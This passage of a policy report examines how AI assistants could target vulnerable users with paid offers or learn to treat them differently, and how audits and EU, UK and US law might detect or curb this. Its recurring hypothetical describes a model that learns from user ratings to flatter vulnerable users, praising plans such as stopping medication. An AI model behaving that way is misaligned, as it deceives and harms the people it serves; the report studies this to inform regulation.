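| Stake factor | How much service the customer gets relative to the default | The user's message limit, model quality and computing time relative to others on the same plan |
| Closing line value | How good the customer's decisions are, whatever happens later | How often the user turns down a recommendation when a better option was available |
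| VIP host | Whether the company makes a special effort to keep the customer | Whether the user is in a group chosen for extra notifications, discounts or targeted promotions |

The middle row takes the most work because independent reviewers would have to judge a sample of recommendations. If 8 of the 20 products an assistant recommended to someone were worse than an available alternative, and the person turned down 6 of those 8, their score would be 75%. The regulator would then check whether users with low scores got worse recommendations or more promotions than users with high scores.

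A similar request to AI companies should add a random sample of ordinary users and a measure of vulnerability, both of which the first Massachusetts request lacked. The commission came closer to measuring vulnerability in its follow-up questions, when it asked what share of VIPs used tools such as cooling-off periods. For AI services, the equivalent would be the share of users receiving heavy promotion who had asked for reminders to take a break.

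The commission's staff suggested repeating the exercise twice a year with the same accounts. For an assistant, the natural time to repeat the request is after each major model update. In Massachusetts, companies whose terms didn't match the request had two days to contact the commission. The regulator should copy this rule, because an AI company may well have a very useful field called "likely to respond" but none called "vulnerable."

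A regulator's request for account data would work well for detecting designed segmentation, because a company that sorts users by rules or scores usually has to store the result. A model that has learned to treat people differently may leave no such record, so the regulator would also have to request conversations to detect learned segmentation.

### How auditors could obtain the data

The Massachusetts sportsbooks answered voluntarily, but some regulators can require companies to answer. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. The FTC used this power to study surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. In January 2025 it reported that companies draw on a wide range of such data. Priyanshu and colleagues cite the FTC study as a precedent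 for their own.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. These rules cover an AI assistant only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. The law also requires a yearly outside audit, but Solarova and colleagues report that these audits rely mostly on methods from financial accounting and IT controls, which suit systems that change much less than recommenders do. An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy on minors without using a minor's account to test how the service treats them.

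Individuals in the EU can ask a company for the data it holds about them. Mosnar and colleagues used this right to find out what TikTok had recorded about their bots. If many users pooled the results of such requests, researchers could compare how a company had scored each user.

Users can also donate their conversations. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations from an earlier research project. Users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI had donated 553 conversations, of which 145 were suitable. Another 110 people had talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. All of them had answered questions about depression, anxiety and loneliness. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of people at high psychological risk, and Replika gave more advice to people who were strongly attached to it.

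The researchers rightly call these comparisons exploratory. People chose which conversations to share, and depressed people also write different things, so a chatbot could respond differently to their messages without classifying them as vulnerable. The AI grader also detected only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back or referred someone to outside help. Donated conversations are most useful as examples of what real vulnerable users write, which auditors can use to build better matched profiles.

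Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knew. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal research showing the company knew that posts about appearance made teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. No outside test could have established what the company knew. But a whistleblower chooses what to disclose and may have seen only part of the company, as with the former DraftKings employee who described a model from 2023.

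In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents, and witnesses have to answer questions under oath. The case against Sky Betting and Gaming revealed far more about its profiling than the company had published. But lawsuits take years, and many settle before the evidence becomes public. People can also sue only if they suspect that something happened to them, and someone who got a slightly worse recommendation than a stranger will probably never suspect it.

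Outsiders who run their own tests also face legal risk. Researchers often hide that their accounts are fake so that the platform will treat them like any others. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes how laws against fraud can hinder this work. A regulator that wants independent audits could start by protecting auditors from this risk.

### Which method detects what

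| Method | Kind of segmentation it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings or harm rates | Neither, unless the affected group is large | Hides small groups |
| Matched-profile test in the real product | Both, but can't tell them apart | Invented users, company experiments, recognized tests |
| Matched-profile test through an API | Learned | Misses ads, limits, notifications and other parts of the product |
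| Request for scores, limits and offers | Designed | A model's learned behavior may leave no record |
| Review of what the system maximizes | Designed; for learned, only the incentive | Doesn't show what happened to users |
| Graded conversations by user group | Both | Groups may differ in what they ask |
| Holdout group measured for harm | Both, if it withholds the right feature or training | Needs many users and a good measure of harm |
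| Probe of the model's internal activity | Neither alone; learned, if changing the guess changes the answers | Auditors must know what to look for |
| Donated conversations | Both, weakly | Donors choose what to share |
| Whistleblowers and lawsuits | Mostly designed | Depend on someone already knowing or suspecting |

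## Rules that could reach AI assistants

Lawmakers had shops, advertisers or social media in mind when they wrote most of the rules that could apply to an AI assistant. Two hypothetical cases show how far those rules apply to AI assistants.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant has 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 are vulnerable. The company trains a model to predict how much an offer for a $200 online course would increase each user's spending, then sends the offer to the 5,000 users with the highest predicted increases. Vulnerable users make up 2% of all users but 20% of those 5,000, so half of all vulnerable users get the offer. This is designed segmentation, even though nobody at the company set out to find vulnerable people.

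In the flattering model case, the company trains the assistant on users' ratings. The model learns to praise whatever the 2,000 vulnerable users propose, including plans to stop taking their medication, while giving everyone else sound advice. Nobody at the company knows about this learned segmentation.

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act has banned some exploitative uses of AI since February 2, 2025. Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority must prove that a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation," that its objective or effect is to materially distort the person's behavior, and that this distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. National authorities enforce the ban, in some cases alongside the European Commission's AI Office. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide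 turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers effects as well as intentions, so it could apply to the flattering model even though nobody intended the flattery. Encouraging someone with a serious mental illness to stop their medication is also likely to cause significant harm. But an authority would have trouble protecting users who are only lonely. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban accept that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a social or economic situation, but they exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it.

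Under the guidelines, such cases fall to the neighboring ban in Article 5(1)(a), which protects everyone from "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that cause significant harm. The guidelines recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, without anyone intending it, so the ban may cover the flattering model despite the word "purposefully". No court has yet had to decide whether ordinary flattery is a manipulative or deceptive technique in this sense.

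The rules are harder to apply to the paid offers. Losing $200 is serious for someone with $300 in the bank but not for most people, so an authority could prove significant harm for only some of the recipients. Under the AI Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. The company's score doesn't record why anyone responds to offers, so the authority would have to study who received them and show a link to age, disability or poverty.

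Roeingh (2026) argues in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that lawmakers did not design these bans with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. Someone who relies on an assistant a little more each month may never make a single harmful decision that an authority could point to.

### Advertising limits and unfair practices

The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. It also bars them from showing ads based on profiling to people they are reasonably certain are minors. National regulators enforce these rules, and the European Commission supervises the largest platforms. Neither has to prove that an ad harmed anyone.

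But under this law, a platform is a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat with an assistant usually doesn't do. Even on a platform, the owner of the paid offers could avoid the ban by building its score from clicks and purchase times, as long as these didn't reveal anything about health. The limits don't affect the flattering model because it shows no ads.

In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten describe a person who tells a chatbot about insomnia or anxiety and later sees ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps. They argue that the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, do not directly address this risk. The GDPR may still offer indirect protection. A conversation about insomnia is probably health data, which a company generally needs explicit consent to use for advertising, but many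 people would give that consent without reading what they were agreeing to.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers more businesses because it applies to anyone who sells to consumers. An authority must show that a practice falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' economic behavior, but it doesn't have to prove significant harm. If the seller could reasonably foresee that a practice would mainly affect a vulnerable group, the authority judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group.

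The company's own uplift scores would help to prove that the paid offers change what people buy, but every successful advertisement does that. The authority must also show that the offer appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, which uplift scores don't measure. For that, it would need to look at what information the offer contained, when people received it and what the company knew about them.

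### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing this directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the old rules were written for a market without personalization, in-app purchases or an economy built on data and attention. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position yet. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, so companies probably won't have to follow it before 2028.

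The change from a directive to a regulation matters mainly for enforcement, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly rather than through national laws. Under the proposal, it could investigate widespread violations itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The proposal also changes the definition of a vulnerable consumer. The current definition lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. The new one replaces infirmity with disability and adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment." In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal academics Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances.

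Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy advisor at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less satisfied. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* argues that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A recent widow would probably meet the new test, but someone who is tired and lonely at one in the morning might not, because an authority would have to show that their situation was grave enough to impair their judgment.

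The biggest gap is in advertising. The Commission's president had asked for action on online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes." According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the Commission's July 2025 public consultation listed ads that take advantage of personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states. The impact assessment's preferred option then included a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities. That ban would have fit the paid offers almost exactly, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it is missing from the proposal's article on advertising, which covers only minors and sensitive data.

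A separate article would ban some harmful personalized prices, but only if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers wouldn't have to collect more data to find out. This protects privacy but gives a company a reason not to check. The owner of the paid offers could keep a score that predicts spending, never compare it with signs of distress, and truthfully say it didn't know which customers were vulnerable.

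The proposal would work better against the flattering model. It would ban companies from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers." Unlike the similar rule for platforms, this ban would cover every business that sells to consumers online. Because the wording is "likely to," the company wouldn't have to intend the deception or manipulation. As Sibony and colleagues note, the proposal states that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, so an authority wouldn't have to show that flattered users bought anything. It would still have to persuade a court that an assistant's answers are part of its interface, and not only content that appears there.

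The proposal also lists ten designs as always unfair, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion app that keeps pressing users to stay after they say goodbye might break that rule, although a single "before you go" message might not.

The proposal mostly requires an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay. It also covers AI that simulates a relationship to keep people talking, according to a press report on the leaked draft, republished as Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that 58% of the consultation's respondents who wanted EU action preferred that users opt in, and fears a repeat of cookie banners.

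An off switch would do little about learned flattery. The 2,000 vulnerable users would have to notice that the assistant was flattering them, and most of them probably think the assistant is right. There is also no obvious feature to switch off, since the same model produces both the flattery and the useful answers.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on September 17, 2026, takes a stricter approach to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Roeingh reports that providers would have to avoid features and "system behaviors" that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. That wording could cover behavior a model learned by itself. But providers would have to test for a harm that may take months to appear, and the rule is meant to protect minors, not lonely adults. As of December 1, both acts were still proposals. *From Buzzword to Legal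 Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies them as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

### RTM v Bonne Terre

The Sky Betting case tested whether data protection law could cover what these proposals leave out. The gambler known as RTM sued Bonne Terre, the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming, over its cookies, its use of his data and its targeted marketing between 2017 and 2019. He argued that all this was unlawful and had made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have, and he sought compensation for that uplift.

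On January 23, 2025, the High Court ruled that the company's activities were unlawful because RTM had not validly consented, even though he had taken deliberate steps that looked like consent. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Mrs Justice Collins Rice found that he was legally able to consent and had wanted the marketing, perhaps even "craved" it. But she held that he belonged to a small group of people whose gambling had left them unable to make a free choice about the marketing.

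This reasoning protected the kind of person a persuadability score would identify. But companies would have found it very hard to follow, because they can't see whether someone who ticks a box is acting under compulsion.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on April 21, 2026. It held that the test of consent is objective, so it doesn't matter whether the person was vulnerable or whether the company knew about a gambling problem. The UK's data protection regulator, which had joined the case to help the court, had argued that the company's knowledge could matter.

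The appeal judges also found that Collins Rice had decided the issue in a procedurally unfair way. RTM hadn't framed the case around an inability to consent, so the company had little chance to answer that argument. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) reports that the case is going back to the High Court. RTM no longer has the favorable ruling on liability but could still win.

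The appeal ruling makes consent a strong defense for the paid offers in the UK. A user who clearly agreed to personalized offers has consented, even if their score is high and their situation is desperate. The best remaining argument is that someone who agrees to "offers chosen for you" may not have given informed and specific consent to a system that looks for the people most likely to spend more. UK law also requires companies to process personal data fairly, whether or not the person consented, and lets people stop direct marketing at any time by objecting.

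Data protection law is poorly suited to stopping an assistant from flattering vulnerable users. It limits how a company uses people's data, but the harm comes from what the assistant tells them. If the assistant identifies vulnerable users by how they write, turning off memory and marketing may change nothing.

British consumer law may be more useful. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, people can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices without going to court first.

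### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal law on exploiting vulnerable consumers, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

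If every vulnerable user who gets the paid offer buys the course and regrets it, their losses total $200,000. The FTC can treat a small loss to many people as a substantial injury. The company would answer that anyone can avoid the loss by ignoring the offer. The FTC would then need the scores to show that the company had picked out people who were less able than others to ignore it.

Unfairness doesn't require intent either, so the test could in principle apply to the flattering model. Users couldn't easily avoid an injury they didn't know about, and secret flattery has few benefits to weigh against that injury. But it would be hard to prove that flattery caused the injury, because someone who stopped taking medication after the assistant praised the idea might have stopped anyway.

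Deception is often simpler to prove, because the FTC can compare what a company promised with what it does. OpenAI has promised that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. If a company broke promises like these, the FTC could act without proving that anyone was vulnerable, but a company that promises nothing avoids this risk.

FTC staff once took a close interest in this problem. In letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, Senator Edward Markey (2026) cites FTC publications, since deleted from its website, about companies that exploit people's attachment to chatbots and disguise ads. Deleting them doesn't change the law, but companies may take it as a sign of the agency's priorities.

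In a letter that OpenAI doesn't have to answer, Markey also asked whether someone who talks to ChatGPT during a crisis might later see ads based on that conversation, and whether any advertising deal would influence how the company trains its models. An advertiser that paid to influence training could change ChatGPT's answers without showing users an ad they could notice.

The FTC can demand information from companies. In September 2025, it did so from seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the owner of Character.ai. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. Those are the right records for both imaginary cases, but the inquiry concentrates on minors and creates no new duties for the companies.

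### State chatbot laws and pricing notices

States have moved faster than Congress. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has similar requirements and adds reminders for minors to take a break. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

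By the end of July 2026, nearly 100 more bills had led to chatbot laws in 16 states, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Ten of the new laws have provisions specifically for minors, partly because a White House executive order discourages burdensome state AI laws but exempts those on child safety.

These laws mostly address self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence, so they are much more relevant to the flattering model than to the paid offers. But reminding users that an assistant is a machine does not improve its advice. An assistant could give the reminder every three hours and refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and still praise a user's plan to stop taking medication.

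Many of the state bills cover only companion chatbots. JCOTS argues that it makes little sense to separate these from general assistants, since people also use general assistants for companionship and the risks come from the same technology. It says researchers worry about designs such as those that flatter users or prolong conversations, and it recommends that Virginia regulate designs like these and protect adults as well from extreme harm.

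For paid offers, a New York law on personalized pricing is more relevant. Since November 2025, many businesses there have had to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" next to personalized prices. The state's attorney general enforces the law and doesn't have to show that the price was unfair. If the company in the imaginary case sold the course for $200 to some people and $150 to others based on their data, it would have to show the notice. But it charges everyone $200 and uses their data only to decide who gets the offer, so it doesn't have to show the notice.

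### The SAFE Bet Act as a model

A federal sports betting bill comes closer to banning the paid offers themselves. Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko, who have also been questioning FanDuel about its VIP program, reintroduced the SAFE Bet Act in March 2025. States would need federal approval for their betting programs and would have to meet minimum standards on advertising, affordability and AI. Sportsbooks could not use AI to track an individual's bets, tailor offers to that person, or create products such as microbets. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

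The ban on individual offers would require less proof than the AI Act or the FTC's unfairness test. A regulator would have to prove only that a company used AI to aim an offer at a person, not that the person was vulnerable, suffered harm or responded because of the targeting. If a similar ban covered AI assistants, it would stop the paid offers. New York's proposed ban on AI-tailored gambling offers works similarly, and both bans depend on how the law defines AI.

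Lawmakers can justify a broad ban on individual offers in betting because a successful offer usually costs the customer money. If applied to AI assistants, the same ban would also stop an assistant from suggesting a cheaper phone plan to someone who has complained about their bill, because that is an individual offer too.

The ban on tracking would be even harder to copy for AI assistants. An assistant that remembers a user's allergies is tracking that user. Betting companies also have to track deposits to notice when a customer is losing control, so a ban would need an exception for tools that protect people. Because flattery isn't an offer, none of the bill's limits would affect the flattering model.

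### Notices, bans and duties

A future law could work in several other ways. For the paid offers, the choice between these approaches depends on how many vulnerable people each would protect. The figures below continue the imaginary case. The second row assumes that removing sensitive data would make the score slightly worse at identifying vulnerable users.

| How the company chooses 5,000 people for the offer | Vulnerable users who get it |
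|---|---|
| Highest predicted extra spending, using all data | 1,000 |
| The same ranking without health data or sensitive chats | 800 |
| At random | 100 |

A notice would leave the first row unchanged but tell each recipient why they got the offer. Some would then ignore the offer. However, companies have a strong incentive to make notices vague, as sportsbooks did in the letters Massachusetts requires them to send to bettors whose wagers they limit. A company also can't warn people about flattery it hasn't discovered.

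The second row covers rules that ban certain inputs. Regulators can check compliance by looking at a list of data fields, which makes these bans popular with lawmakers. But other data can stand in for what the law removes. A person who writes long messages at three in the morning and buys whatever the assistant suggests may still score as highly vulnerable, even if the model receives no data about their health.

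Lawmakers could instead forbid a company to choose who receives an offer based on how much more each person will spend because of it. If the company then picked recipients at random, the number of vulnerable recipients would fall to 100. Applying this ban to all advertising would forbid most of what online advertisers do. The ban is easier to defend for products that often do harm when they work as intended, such as gambling, high-interest loans and unproven treatments.

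An objective can also be part of training. A rule could require the company to show that harmful answers score lower than sound ones among the users most likely to reward harm. This would be better than a ban on learning from users' ratings, which would be too broad because learning from ratings also makes a model clearer and more useful.

Several legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, have proposed that companies holding people's data should owe those people a duty of loyalty or a similar obligation, much as lawyers owe their clients. A company under such a duty couldn't use what it knows about people against their interests. The duty would cover the paid offers without requiring a list of vulnerable groups or a threshold for harm, and it suits assistants well because people ask them for advice.

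The main objection to a duty to serve users' interests is that somebody has to decide what those interests are. If someone asks for the best cigars and can afford them, an assistant that lectures them about cancer serves them no better than one that sells them too many. One reply is that the duty should follow the user's own aims and forbid only putting the company ahead of the user. That makes the rule less paternalistic but weaker against flattery, since a user who is flattered about a plan wants the plan to succeed. To cover flattery, lawmakers would also have to require reasonable care in looking for unintended harm.

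Mandatory audits are the only option in this section that could find a flattering model before someone gets hurt, provided that auditors compare the answers it gives to different users. But audits don't prohibit anything, so companies would also need a duty to fix what auditors find. Otherwise, a company could publish a worrying result and change nothing.

A new EU directive on product liability lets people seek compensation after a product has harmed them. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless or intended harm. The directive covers medically recognized psychological damage but not purely financial losses. For example, a user who stopped their medication after an AI assistant flattered them, and then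 had a breakdown, could have a claim, but a user who only wasted $200 on a course could not.

Liability without fault also keeps companies from benefiting from ignorance, as betting companies do when a case depends on what they knew about a customer's disorder. Its weakness is that a flattered user is unlikely to suspect anything and so won't sue.

### Objections

Companies object to the cost of the planned law. In a joint letter of March 16, 2026, business associations complained that it contradicted the EU's promises of simpler rules and greater competitiveness (DIGITALEUROPE, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). According to the Eastmoney article, the German government objected in October and would rather amend the existing directives.

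According to the same article, the Commission estimates that complying with the Digital Fairness Act would cost companies €678 million a year and benefit consumers by €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time saved. It puts the purely financial benefit at €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly €8 billion a year, which is about 12 times the cost. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from Europe's main federation of consumer groups, cites a similar figure for annual financial harm, at least €7.9 billion. The Commission's estimates are for its own proposal and cover all online business, so they are little help in estimating what rules for AI assistants would cost.

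Audits would burden small companies most. A $200,000 audit costs 20 cents per user for an assistant with a million users, but $20 per user for one with 10,000. Lawmakers could limit the full duty to large services, as the EU did with its strictest rules for platforms, but this would miss some small companies with bad practices. DeepAI, which is much smaller than OpenAI, showed an ad for a depression course to a supposed 12-year-old.

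People could also lose personalization they like. If a law made companies wary of using any sign of distress, an assistant might stop adjusting its tone for someone who is grieving, or stop suggesting a free debt adviser to someone who can't pay their rent. This is a good argument against banning inputs such as signs of distress, but a weak one against banning objectives. If a law only banned working out who would spend more, a company could still use what it knows to help the person.

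The most difficult objection is that protecting vulnerable users takes the same data as exploiting them, as with sportsbooks' harm-detection models. If the law requires a company to look for signs of distress, the company will end up with a list of distressed users that its marketing department could use to target them.

A company can sometimes protect vulnerable users without identifying them. It can stop its chatbot from begging anyone to stay, and keep loan ads out of everyone's late-night conversations. Such rules protect people the company would never have identified, but they also inconvenience some who didn't need protection. Where a company does have to identify vulnerable users, the law can forbid it to use the signals that identify them for anything else, and require it to record every use. An inspector could then check whether the marketing team had ever opened the list of those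 users. The records wouldn't stop a company determined to misuse the list, but they would provide evidence that it had.

JCOTS concedes that there is little scientific evidence that particular chatbot designs cause harm across the population. It recommends legislation anyway, because some of the known harms are extreme and companies hold most of the data that could settle the question. It also wants legislators to review each law's effects after passing it. By that reasoning, the duty to open records to independent researchers should come early, since it is less burdensome than a ban and would let researchers find out whether a ban is necessary.
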